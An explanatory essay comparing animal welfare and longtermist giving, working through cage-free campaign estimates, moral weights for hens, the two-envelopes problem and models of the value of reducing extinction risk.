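# Animal welfare or the long-term future: comparing the two as causes for giving

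## The two causes and why they are hard to compare

Some donors choose charities only by how much good the money will do. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to decide where to give. One of the movement's foundational ideas is that donors can compare whole fields of charity and choose one on that basis, as Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that reviews animal charities, wrote in an older post, *ACE Highlight*. Two of the fields that compete for this money are animal welfare and the long-term future. Animal welfare giving aims to improve the lives of animals, mostly farmed ones, usually within years or decades. Longtermist giving funds efforts chosen for their expected effect on the world centuries or more from now, such as work to lower the risk of human extinction.

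Fields such as animal welfare and the long-term future are usually called cause areas. Rethink Priorities, a research group that opened a fund in May 2026 to split donations across causes, notes that people typically define cause areas by who benefits: humans alive now, animals, or people in the far future. These labels are handy but a bit misleading, because donors fund specific projects, such as a campaign or a laboratory, and two projects under the same label can differ enormously in what they achieve.

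### Hens and cages

The Humane League, a charity that works mainly for chickens, meets with food companies such as restaurant chains and supermarkets and asks them to pledge publicly to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If a company refuses, campaigners use petitions, open letters and protests. Once a company has pledged, staff track whether it reports progress, and the pressure resumes if it stalls. Mills and Sweeney (2025), in *It Only Takes 50 Cents*, written for the charity, explain that winning over one shopper helps perhaps a dozen animals, while a new purchasing policy changes conditions for every hen in a company's supply chain, year after year.

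They also publish the sum behind their headline figure:

hens spared per dollar = (hens under pledges × share of pledges fulfilled × the charity's share of the credit) ÷ (cost of winning the pledges + cost of enforcing them)

Mills and Sweeney set the charity's share of the credit at half. They treat a company that reports nothing as having done nothing. Where a company does not disclose its purchases, they estimate its egg use and convert that to a number of hens, at 281 eggs per hen per year. Their estimate for 2015 to 2024 is about two hens per dollar.

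The 2025 review of the same charity, Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League*, gives a much higher figure, about 11 hens per dollar. The gap is at least partly because the charity's own figure includes the cost of winning the pledges, while the reviewers counted only the cost of holding companies to them afterwards. The reviewers also put the benefit at 88 suffering-adjusted days per dollar, or eight per hen, a unit that weights time by how bad the suffering is. They gave these estimates only moderate weight, mainly because it is very hard to say what the companies would have done without the pressure.

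Still, giving to animal welfare has visible results. According to the *Humane League Annual Report 2025*, 46.4% of US laying hens now live outside cages, and companies have fulfilled 92% of the pledges that fell due by 2024. Cage-free hens still live on commercial egg farms, but Animal Charity Evaluators found strong evidence that they suffer significantly less than hens in cages. It was less optimistic about the pledges due in 2025, which made up over 40% of the total, because most of the companies behind them were not reporting progress.

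### A virus in the sewage

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $3,430,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The money went to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory for research and development on early warning of pandemics (Good Ventures, *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*, 2025).

The observatory looks for new pathogens in city wastewater. Its staff worry most about a "stealth" pathogen, something like a faster-spreading HIV, which could infect a great many people before anyone noticed. Ordinary surveillance uses tests for particular viruses, and nobody can design one for a virus they have never seen. The NAO team instead sequences all the genetic material in a sample and uses software to search for signs of anything novel or engineered. Any one virus makes up a tiny fraction of the material in sewage, so the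 team must sequence an enormous amount to find it. This had recently become affordable, as the price had dropped below $1,000 per billion read pairs (the raw fragments of sequence the machines produce), an eighth of what the team had estimated two years earlier. The grant paid for a year of scaling up, with a target of three large sequencing runs a week. By March 2026 the project had been renamed SecureBio Detection, and SecureBio reported that it and its partners had made 1.3 trillion reads available to other researchers.

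The funder most likely paid for a lot of data that showed no engineered virus. The team thought it unlikely that such a virus was spreading at the time or would be within the year. Nearly all the value of the grant lies in the unlikely case that one does spread, and no campaigner will ever be able to count the people it spared. Grants for work on the risk from AI are similar. Coefficient Giving has asked for proposals on AI governance because people might deliberately misuse advanced systems, or lose control of systems that act autonomously, and a grant that helps prevent such a catastrophe has no visible result.

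The expected value of every option has a near-term component, which comes from effects within about a century, and a long-run component, which comes from later effects. A stealth pandemic would kill people who are alive today, and MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, notes that someone who thinks extinction risk is high this century, and cheap to reduce, could favour reducing it purely for the present generation's sake. Likewise, when Open Philanthropy explained its first grants for cage-free campaigns for hens, the writer did not see them as a "short-term-only" approach. Donors disagree about how large the two components are for each option, and about how much the long-run component should count.

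### Longtermism, ordinary and strong

In its ordinary form, longtermism holds that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time", the definition MacAskill settled on in 2021. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use nearly the same words in *Essays on Longtermism*. This is a modest claim, since a key priority leaves room for others. A person can hold it and still give half their money to hen welfare.

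Strong longtermism holds that influencing the long-term future is *the* key moral priority, not just *a* key priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to make this precise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, including how to spend money that can go to any cause, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin about 100 years from now. This is the axiological version of the thesis, which is about which options are better. The deontic version makes the corresponding claim about what people ought to do. A donor who accepts either version can begin by considering only far-future effects.

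Much longtermist work aims to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's value. A dictatorship that never ended could count as such a loss even if it came to power without killing anyone.

Greaves and MacAskill compare work on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000. They use bednets as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term. In a footnote they allow that work against factory farming might do more good, but they set it aside to avoid comparing species. The best-known argument for strong longtermism therefore leaves out the comparison that a donor choosing between helping hens and reducing extinction risk has to make. Greaves and MacAskill add that even quite large increases in the near-term figure would do little to weaken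 their case.

### Different units and a bridge

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites an estimate by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, that companies have a 60% chance of keeping their cage-free pledges. On that estimate, a pledge that covers 100,000 hens has an expected value of 60,000 hens out of cages. Likewise, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of 8,000 lives saved. Rethink Priorities explains in the introduction to its CURVE series on choosing causes that the chance of success can keep shrinking without reducing expected value, provided the stakes grow in proportion, and arguments for longtermist giving rely heavily on this.

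Donors also need to know each option's marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good the next dollar would do, as opposed to the average dollar already spent. The Humane League's figure of two hens per dollar is an average over ten years, and Mills and Sweeney concede that the companies still holding out may take more time and money. By contrast, a dollar now buys far more wastewater sequencing than it used to.

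The two causes also measure their results in different units, and nobody has an intuitive sense of how to convert between them. Animal charities count hens, suffering-adjusted days, or hen-years. A hen-year is one year of one hen's life that a campaign affects, and Animal Charity Evaluators cites an estimate that corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 hen-years per dollar. People who work on extinction count changes in probability. Greaves and MacAskill borrow an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the chance of an extinction-level pandemic over the coming century by 1% in relative terms. They put that chance at about 1 in 22,000, so the spending would lower it by about 1 in 2.2 million.

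People usually compare the two causes by comparing each with global health. Global health has its own unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy human life lost to death or illness. WHO's *Global burden of disease* describes the calculation, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they lose by living in less than full health. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, has produced careful estimates of what it costs to save lives, which others can use as a benchmark.

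*Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken* estimates that these campaigns avert 1.6 to 4.6 DALYs per dollar, or 161 to 462 times as many as GiveWell's top charities (which implies that those charities avert a DALY for about $100). Longtermist analysts multiply the cut in extinction probability by the number of future lives at stake and compare the result with bednets. Both comparisons depend on disputed numbers, the first on a rate of exchange between a hen's suffering and a human's, and the second on a guess at how many people are still to come. A near-term benchmark several hundred times better than bednets is also a fair test of what "quite large" means in Greaves and MacAskill's reassurance, and the result depends on which guess about the future is used.

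Few people work on comparing different causes. Davis observes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that GiveWell compares health charities and Animal Charity Evaluators compares animal charities, but no similar organization compares the two fields with each other, let alone with work on AI risk. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of the resources that effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparisons across causes.

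### Four judgments

Anyone who ranks a cage-free campaign against a pandemic grant has to make four judgments. Davis adds that donors make these judgments even if they never write them down. This is hard to dispute, because donors who give everything to malaria nets on the grounds that animals are "a separate issue" are taking a view about what animals are worth.

1. How much does an animal's suffering count? The answer takes the form of a moral weight, the number that converts a year of an animal's suffering into a human equivalent. Measurements of behaviour or brains can inform it, but they cannot produce it without some ethical assumption about what to measure.
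2. How much is the future worth? This covers how many lives may follow, how good they will be, and whether a benefit in a thousand years counts for as much as the same benefit tomorrow.
3. How should a donor treat uncertainty? Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent between a sure 8,000 lives and the one-in-a-million gamble above. Many people are not, and their reasons pull in different directions. In the analysis by Rethink Priorities, a donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes leans further towards preventing extinction, while a donor who most wants to avoid wasting the money leans towards helping people who already exist. A donor who distrusts shaky probabilities marks down any option whose score depends on them.
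4. What should a donor do when moral theories conflict? Contractualism, on which morality is about what we can justify to each person our actions affect, favours the surest global health spending over work on existential risk and probably over most animal work, Rethink Priorities argues, even where the others have higher expected value. A donor who finds that theory half convincing could follow whichever view seems likeliest, average the verdicts somehow, or divide the budget.

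The second judgment can outweigh the rest. When a reader asked how its model handles effects more than 500 years away, Rethink Priorities replied that, with full weight on distant periods, the vast majority of the expected benefit of avoiding an existential catastrophe lies in the long run. Any weight meaningfully above zero therefore gives projects that reduce this risk a very large score. If that is right, a donor might save a lot of effort by ranking every charity on the long-run component alone and ignoring hens per dollar and DALYs.

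MacAskill himself noticed that this could go wrong. Long-run effects might make up most of what each action is worth and still be much the same from one action to the next, so that short-run effects explain most of the gap between a better action and a worse one. In that case, a donor should study the short-run effects, however vast the future may be. So anyone choosing between the hens and the sewage has to ask whether long-run effects should decide how charities are ranked, even if most expected value lies in the far future.

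## Converting animal suffering into human terms

A donor cannot judge whether the far future outweighs a cage-free campaign without knowing what the campaign achieves in the near term, and that means putting hens and people on one scale. Analysts do it by multiplication:

human-equivalent DALYs averted per dollar = hens helped per dollar × DALYs averted per hen × moral weight of a hen

The middle term covers how long a hen spends in better housing and how much less she suffers there, counted as if she were human. The moral weight then adjusts for the difference between hens and humans. It combines the probability that hens are sentient (able to feel anything at all) with their welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst they can feel, as a fraction of the same gap in humans.

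### Ten hens per dollar

In 2026, Rethink Priorities combined The Humane League's figure of two hens per dollar and Animal Charity Evaluators' figure of about 11 into one estimate for its cross-cause fund.

The charity's figure is low partly because it counts each place in a flock once, however many hens later pass through it. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* explains that the charity's staff see no evidence that companies would eventually give up cages without pressure, so they don't treat a campaign as bringing the change forward by some number of years, and they don't multiply by years.

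Rethink Priorities thought this too conservative. It assumed that each campaign, by making companies switch sooner, had helped 6 to 15 times as many hens as the charity reported, which raises the estimate from two hens per dollar to between 12 and 30. It then cut that range by 70%, to between 3.6 and 9, because a dollar in 2026 probably achieves much less than the average dollar of the previous decade. It modeled Animal Charity Evaluators' range of 2 to 44 hens per dollar as a skewed distribution with a mean of 14. Giving the two sources equal weight, it estimated 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

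The organisation called the 70% "a rough guess". Vasco Grilo, who publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for animal charities, objected that Animal Charity Evaluators' figure should be discounted somewhat too, because it is also an average, over $7.65 million of spending. He added that a campaign that hastens only the end of a company's transition does half as much good as one that also hastens the start. Rethink Priorities agreed that marginal figures would be preferable, and conceded that the two sources may overlap, in which case the true range is wider.

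Still, 10 is not unreasonable. Most earlier work relied on a 2019 report by Saulius Šimčikas. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, which replicates several published estimates, summarizes that report's findings as 42 hens per dollar for campaigns between 2005 and 2018. Open Philanthropy later guessed that the next dollar for farmed animals does about a fifth as much good as Šimčikas's average, which would be about eight hens per dollar.

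### What leaving a cage is worth to a hen

The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, estimates how many hours a hen spends in each of four grades of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. A caged hen spends 323 hours of her laying life in disabling distress because she has no nest. Moving her to a cage-free barn would cut this to 16 hours.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities converted these hours into DALYs by comparing the description of each grade of pain with the weights that health economists give to human illnesses. They put a year of annoying pain at 0.01 to 0.02 DALYs, hurtful pain at 0.1 to 0.25, disabling pain at 2 to 10, and excruciating pain at 60 to 150. A figure above one means that a year of such pain outweighs a year of healthy life. The 307 hours of disabling pain are about 3.5% of a year, so sparing a hen that pain is worth 0.07 to 0.35 DALYs. *Explaining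 the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* adds up all the kinds of pain and gets about 0.24 DALYs per hen over her laying life, which lasts a year or a little more. Disabling pain makes up roughly 80% of that total, so the result depends heavily on which weight between 2 and 10 is right.

This step has had much less attention than it deserves. In *Discussion thread* (2024), a public debate on whether animal welfare or global health should get an extra $100 million, one participant who works in animal welfare called it the core question and asked for biologists, animal behaviour experts and health experts to work on it together. The replication shows how much it matters. Three published estimates used the same welfare range for chickens, the same report on hens per dollar and the same data on pain, yet they rated cage-free campaigns at 35, 60 and 1,500 times as good as bednets. Grilo's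 estimate of 1,500 was so high mainly because he used pain weights about ten times those of Rethink Priorities, and partly because he did not adjust for diminishing returns. According to the replication, the estimate of 60 was too low because the model spread a caged hen's pain over 1.6 years when the pain data covered about one year. The replicator could not explain the estimate of 35.

### The Moral Weight Project

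Between May 2021 and October 2022 a team at Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how intensely 11 farmed species can feel, compared with humans. Bob Fischer, a philosopher, led this Moral Weight Project. The team made four assumptions:

- Utilitarianism: people ought to maximise expected welfare.
- Hedonism: welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences.
- Valence symmetry: a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity matter equally.
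- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whatever species has them.

Because nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, Rethink Priorities began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may help an animal recognise what matters, compare unlike options on a common scale, or learn. The theories suggest that strong feelings are linked to a rich emotional life, complex decisions or a complex picture of the world. The team listed about a hundred traits that bear on those capacities and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. Some traits are quantities, such as the change in heart rate in response to painful heat, which is about twice as large in humans as in chickens. Others are behaviours, such as reacting to offspring in distress, which hens do and shrimp do not.

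The researchers used several models to turn the findings into scores, then combined the models by random simulation. They left out some models, including an "Equality Model" that critics could have accused of favouring animals. They also allowed for the possibility that some species have more experience per second than humans do, which raised the scores of some animals. They then multiplied each score by the probability that the species is sentient, which they put at about 80% for chickens.

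The median estimate of how strongly a chicken can feel at a given moment, relative to a person, is 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. The medians for pigs and shrimp are 0.515 and 0.031. Because these figures compare single moments and a person lives far longer than a chicken, 0.332 does not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

Some of the results look odd, such as bees scoring above salmon. The researchers themselves found this implausible but had no non-arbitrary way to correct it. They also scored most traits as either present or absent, although parental care in a hen is not much like parental care in a human. On the other hand, they counted missing studies against the animals. Rethink Priorities describes the figures as placeholders, though the best available, and Fischer has since conceded that welfare ranges aren't moral weights "without some key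 philosophical assumptions". The two are equal if hedonism and unitarianism are both true, and the calculations that follow treat them as equal.

The conversion into DALYs depends on whether an animal can suffer as intensely as it can enjoy life. Suppose that human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, and that leaving a cage moves the hen from −2.5 to −1.25. If a year of full human health is worth 50 points, her gain of 1.25 points is worth 0.025 DALYs per year. Now suppose that hens can suffer far more than they can enjoy, so that their range is just as long but runs from −9 to 1. Leaving the cage still moves the hen from half to a quarter of the way down the negative side, but she now gains 2.25 points, or 0.045 DALYs per year.

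### The whole chain

With 10 hens per dollar, 0.24 DALYs per hen and a moral weight of 0.332, a cage-free campaign averts about 0.8 human-equivalent DALYs per dollar, or 800 per $1,000. The 0.332 already includes the chance that hens feel nothing, so discounting for it again would count it twice.

According to *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, averts about 20 DALYs per $1,000. On these numbers the campaign is about 40 times as cost-effective as the nets, or 14 to 116 times across the range of 3.6 to 29 hens. Using Grilo's benchmark of $100 per DALY would double those multiples. The calculation treats 12 or 13 hens out of their cages as equal to one year of healthy human life.

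The campaign and the nets are equally good uses of money if a hen's moral weight is about 1/120. Rethink Priorities' median estimate is well above that, but its 5th percentile, 0.002 or 1/500, is well below. A donor can therefore accept the project's estimates, including their uncertainty, and still give some probability to the nets being better.

### Changing only the moral weight

Many people think a hen matters less than a human because her brain is so much smaller. Grilo turns that thought into a formula in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*:

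moral weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^exponent

He varies the exponent from 0 to 2. At 0, every animal with neurons has the human range. At 1, the range is proportional to the number of neurons, and at 2 it is proportional to the square of that number. Grilo gives a hen 221 million neurons, Wikipedia's figure for the red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor. He gives a human 86 billion, as *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* also reports. A hen therefore has 1/389 as many neurons as a human. Every other number from the example is unchanged in the table.

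| Exponent | Moral weight of a hen | Human-equivalent DALYs per $1,000 | Compared with bednets (20 per $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,400 | campaign 120 times better |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 780 | campaign 39 times better |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 120 | campaign 6 times better |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 6 | nets 3 times better |
| 2 | 0.000007 | 0.016 | nets about 1,260 times better |

The exponent of 0.188 comes from fitting the revised welfare ranges that Fischer published in a book, not from a discovery about brains. Grilo found that it fits those ranges best, explaining 78.6% of their variance. Rethink Priorities' method therefore gives results similar to a rule that an animal needs 209,000 times as many neurons to feel ten times as intensely. Grilo's own best guess for the exponent is 0.5, which means an animal needs 100 times as many. The ranking flips at an exponent of about 0.8.

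Grilo ran the comparison with his own inputs and an exponent of 2, and found that GiveWell's top charities do 135 times as much good per dollar as cage-free campaigns. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, probably because he starts with a higher estimate of the campaigns' benefits. In his earlier *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, he estimated that chicken campaigns were hundreds of times as cost-effective as the same charities. Most of the difference between his two results comes from changing the exponent.

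How seriously should anyone take an exponent of 2? It makes a human's experience about 150,000 times as weighty as a hen's. Grilo doesn't say that he finds this especially plausible, only that he has no way to check values between 0 and 2 and so won't rule them out. That is a thin reason to act on it. There is an argument for exponents above 1, namely that the possible connections in a brain multiply faster than its neurons do, but Adam Shriver, in a report for the Moral Weight Project, found no good evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare, in any proportion. An exponent of 1 is harder to wave away. Several prominent effective altruists have proposed weighting animals by neurons, and 1 is already enough to put the nets ahead. (Grilo himself thinks effects on soil animals may swamp all these figures.)

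### Two envelopes

A donor who can't choose between exponents might take an average. Unfortunately the average depends on which animal serves as the unit.

Suppose a donor thinks a human is equally likely to count for as much as 3 hens, which is roughly the Moral Weight Project's estimate, or 389 hens, which is the estimate based on neuron counts.

- With the human fixed at 1, a hen is worth either 1/3 or 1/389. The average is 0.168, so one human equals about 6 hens.
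- With the hen fixed at 1, a human is worth either 3 or 389. The average is 196, so one human equals 196 hens.

In the worked example, the campaign is 20 times as good as the nets with a weight of 0.168, but the nets are about 1.6 times as good as the campaign with a weight of 1/196, even though the beliefs are identical in both cases.

Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about two envelopes of money, one of which holds twice as much as the other. Whichever you pick, the other seems equally likely to hold double or half your sum, which averages to 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should always swap. Both problems arise because averaging a set of ratios gives a different result from inverting them, averaging, and inverting back.

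The researcher Carl Shulman thinks the problem undermines the Moral Weight Project. He argues that the team largely settled its conclusion in advance by fixing human welfare at 1. If a fly's welfare is set at 1 instead, even a 1% chance that welfare scales with the amount of computation in a brain makes an elephant enormously more important than the fly. If the elephant's welfare is set at 1, the same 1% hardly matters, because it can only move the fly's value from a small number towards zero. Shulman adds that the same reasoning would let thermostats outrank insects. He accepts that the effect is smaller for chickens than for shrimp or flies.

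Michael St. Jules, formerly of Rethink Priorities, defends using human experience as the unit for measuring animal suffering. He argues that people know their own pain directly and that every theory of consciousness starts from it, but that we don't know whether, or how strongly, other animals feel something similar. He therefore takes human experience as the fixed point of the comparison. This seems right if the theories disagree only on facts about hens. It is less convincing if they disagree about what makes any experience valuable, including a human's, because then they share no fixed point.

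Another proposal is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It gives 34 hens to a human whichever unit the donor starts from, and makes the campaign about 3.5 times as good as the nets. But getting the same answer from either unit doesn't make that answer accurate. Shulman replies that if you compared the mass of one person with the mass of humanity on a dozen measures, eleven of them per person, the geometric mean would put the two within a factor of ten of each other. Other people would skip the averaging and split the money, giving part of it according to each answer.

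Fischer responds to Shulman by questioning the hypotheses themselves. More neurons might allow more intense pain, but a cleverer animal might also need intense pain less because it has other ways of learning to avoid harm, in which case animals with small brains might feel more. After considering all such possibilities, he expects elephants and flies to differ by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but perhaps not by five or six. He also wants a method whose result isn't determined by whichever unlikely theory implies the biggest gap.

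### Simnegar's argument

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should raise its spending on animals over several years, from an average of 17% of its near-term giving towards a majority. Simnegar used Rethink Priorities' work to estimate that cage-free campaigns do roughly 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, or 100 times as much if the next dollar given to the campaigns does a tenth as much good as the average one.

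A 1,000-fold lead for animal welfare can survive large discounts. Someone who rejects hedonism might hold that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of what matters in a life and that animals have none of the rest, which would cut the lead to 10. Someone who rejects unitarianism might count a unit of human welfare 100 times as heavily as a unit of animal welfare simply because it is human, which would also cut it from 1,000 to 10. Simnegar said that to prioritize people, a funder would have to defend discounts that multiply to about 1,000.

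Simnegar thought such discounts very hard to defend. Patients with chronic muscle and bone pain have said they would accept a treatment with a one-in-five chance of killing them and a four-in-five chance of curing them, which would be a strange choice if pain were only a hundredth or a thousandth of what matters. Discounting by species is also hard to defend, because some humans lack any given trait that might justify it, such as intelligence, speech or creativity, and hardly anyone thinks those humans matter a thousand times less. Simnegar also asked whether we should care less about Danes if they turned out to descend from a different hominid.

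Open Philanthropy replied that, by its own estimates, the good done by the next dollar for animals and the next dollar for people differed by at most a factor of ten, not a thousand. It considered a factor of ten well within the margin of error. It added that a ratio of 1,000 would equate a year of human life with about ten months of one hen's life in better housing. It would not publish its moral weights, but said the disagreement came from a combination of inputs. A commenter then asked why it gave several times as much to work on humans if animals were still ahead. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether the returns in the two areas should be equal.

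The 2026 estimate of hens per dollar considerably weakens Simnegar's argument but doesn't overturn its conclusion. In the worked example, it cuts the lead from 1,000 to 40, so a discount of 100 on either ground now puts the nets ahead, though milder discounts don't. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that giving up hedonism should change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. The project's later summary suggests cutting the animal figures by about two thirds, which would reduce the lead to about 13. A donor who makes that cut and also counts human welfare ten times as heavily would find the two options nearly tied.

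So the claim that animal welfare comes out ahead on almost any view is too strong. One participant in the *Discussion thread* said it was "very hard indeed" to get the ratio of animal welfare to global health below one. Another replied that anyone who values a single human above a whole beehive is already three orders of magnitude away from Rethink Priorities' weights. A third thought bees were a poor test because they may not be conscious, while chickens very probably are. That seems fair, and is a reason to judge the case for hens separately from the case for insects and shrimp. Despite his objections, Shulman favours animal welfare over Open Philanthropy's other near-term grants at the margin, because few other funders support it.

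A separate problem is how much more money animal groups can use well. A participant who had spent several years on corporate campaigns thought existing groups would mostly waste an extra $100 million if they had to spend it within two years. Animal Charity Evaluators judged that The Humane League could use $28.7 million a year well in 2026 and 2027, only $4.4 million more than the revenue it expected for 2025.

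## Putting a value on a small cut in extinction risk

The case for longtermist giving also rests on a multiplication:

lives gained per dollar = cut in the probability of extinction per dollar × lives that survival makes possible

The cut in extinction risk per dollar is tiny, but the value of the future may be enormous. Their product has to exceed about 0.8 DALYs per dollar to beat the cage-free campaign in the worked example, and about 0.02 to beat bednets.

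### 10^26 lives per dollar

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a short version of the calculation. He starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10^58 (a 1 followed by 58 zeros) well-off people. To be cautious, he cuts this to 10^40, which is like giving the estimate a one in 10^18 chance of being right. He then supposes that $10 billion, enough to hire 10,000 people, would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points.

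- Cut in risk per dollar: 0.0001 ÷ 10^10 = 10^-14, or one in 100 trillion.
- Lives gained per dollar: 10^-14 × 10^40 = 10^26.

The calculation needs at least six assumptions:

- Money buys safety at about this price. Adelstein calls the price very conservative, though he also says that the field is shorter of talented people than of money.
- The work doesn't backfire. One commenter noted that Anthropic, which builds advanced AI, and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt it, can hardly both be right, so some donors may be paying to raise the risk.
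- Each dollar does one ten-billionth of what $10 billion would do.
- The extra lives are good ones, for animals as well as people, and creating a good life counts for as much as saving one.
- A minute chance of a vast payoff counts at its full expected value.
- Humanity, once it avoids extinction now, goes on to have the whole of that future.

If we count only people alive today, the result is unremarkable. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, which at $10 billion is $12,500 per life. Bednets save a life for about a third of that. The economist Charles Jones also counts only people alive now in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, but he still argues for heavy spending. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than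 a year's GDP per head. That argument is about what a government should spend, and it doesn't help a donor rank causes. As a commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* points out, the best health charities save lives for about $5,000 each, not $10 million.

So the 10^26 comes from the long-run component, and above all from the assumption that humanity, once saved, stays saved.

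### If the risk never falls

Suppose that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, r, every year, and that each year it survives is worth u. It survives the first year with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

u(1 − r) + u(1 − r)² + u(1 − r)³ + … = u(1 − r)/r

Now remove this year's risk entirely and leave every later year alone. Each term loses one factor of (1 − r), and the sum becomes u/r. The gain is

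u/r − u(1 − r)/r = u

Removing this year's extinction risk is worth exactly one year of value, whatever the level of risk, because two effects cancel. If the risk is high, removing it greatly improves humanity's chances of surviving the year, but something else will probably cause extinction soon afterwards. If the risk is low, a long future follows, but humanity would very likely have reached it anyway.

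Let r be this year's extinction risk and u the value of one year of humanity's survival. Removing a fraction f of this year's risk gains f × u. Lowering the probability itself by d removes a fraction d/r of the risk, so it gains d × u/r. Here u/r is the expected value of the future if humanity is certain to survive this year. At an annual risk of 0.1%, it equals the value of a thousand years.

A commenter used this one-year result against Adelstein. The commenter set u at 10 billion DALYs, one year of healthy life for 10 billion people, multiplied it by Adelstein's 10^-14, and concluded that extinction work costs $10,000 per DALY. That would make it 200 times worse than bednets. The derivation is right, but the commenter applied it to the wrong kind of cut. Adelstein's 10^-14 is an absolute cut in probability, and multiplying it by u treats it as a share of the annual risk. With r at 0.1%,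 the correct sum is

10^-14 × 10^10 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 DALYs per dollar

or $10 per DALY. On these numbers extinction work is five times as good as the nets and an eighth as good as the cage-free campaign. It would draw level with the campaign if the annual risk were 0.0125%, a little over 1% per century.

The commenter's main point still holds. Assuming a constant risk and a population that stays at 10 billion is alone enough to reduce the estimate from 10^26 lives to a tenth of a DALY. About nine tenths of that gain arrives more than a century from now.

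If civilisation grows more valuable over time, a cut in extinction risk is worth more, but growth adds far more when the risk is low than when it is high. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, shows this by extending a model from another philosopher, Toby Ord, and measuring gains in units of the present century's value. Suppose that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains half a unit if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 units if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5 and about 50,000 units. Spreading the cut over time doesn't help much either when the risk is high. At 20% per century and without growth, reducing the risk by a tenth in every century gains only five ninths of a unit.

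This is awkward for longtermists, because many of them argue for work on preventing extinction on the grounds that the risk is high. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stays near that level in later centuries, the future we can expect to save is short.

### The time of perils

The usual way out is the time of perils, the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it. Suppose that the perils last N centuries at a risk of r per century, followed by a much lower risk, s. If a century is worth v, an absolute cut of d this century gains roughly

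d × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v/s

plus a small amount for the perilous centuries themselves. The middle term is the chance of getting through the rest of the perils, and v/s is the value of the safe future on the other side.

The table shows the DALYs per dollar that the full formula gives for Adelstein's 10^-14 cut in risk per dollar, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the perils and a constant population of 10 billion.

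| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 13 | 0.05 |
| one in a million | 8,000 | 1,300 | 0.2 |

If the perils end after two centuries and the risk then settles at 1%, extinction work is worth the same as the cage-free campaign. If the risk settles at one in a million, extinction work is 10,000 times better. If the perils last 50 centuries, the campaign is better in every row. Extinction work is therefore hugely valuable only if the perils are short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second should probably try to enjoy the time left.

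Sagan and Ord hope that the danger will end because humanity will grow wiser, which in Ord's account includes becoming more patient and more united. *High risk, low reward* tries to estimate how much unity could help. If a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, the population that its government cares about would be multiplied by 20. For India or China, which each hold more than 15%, it would be multiplied by less than seven. The hypothesis needs risk to fall much further than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more and more on safety until the risk dwindles. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come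 from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. The model's result also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but each country would rather let others pay for safety.

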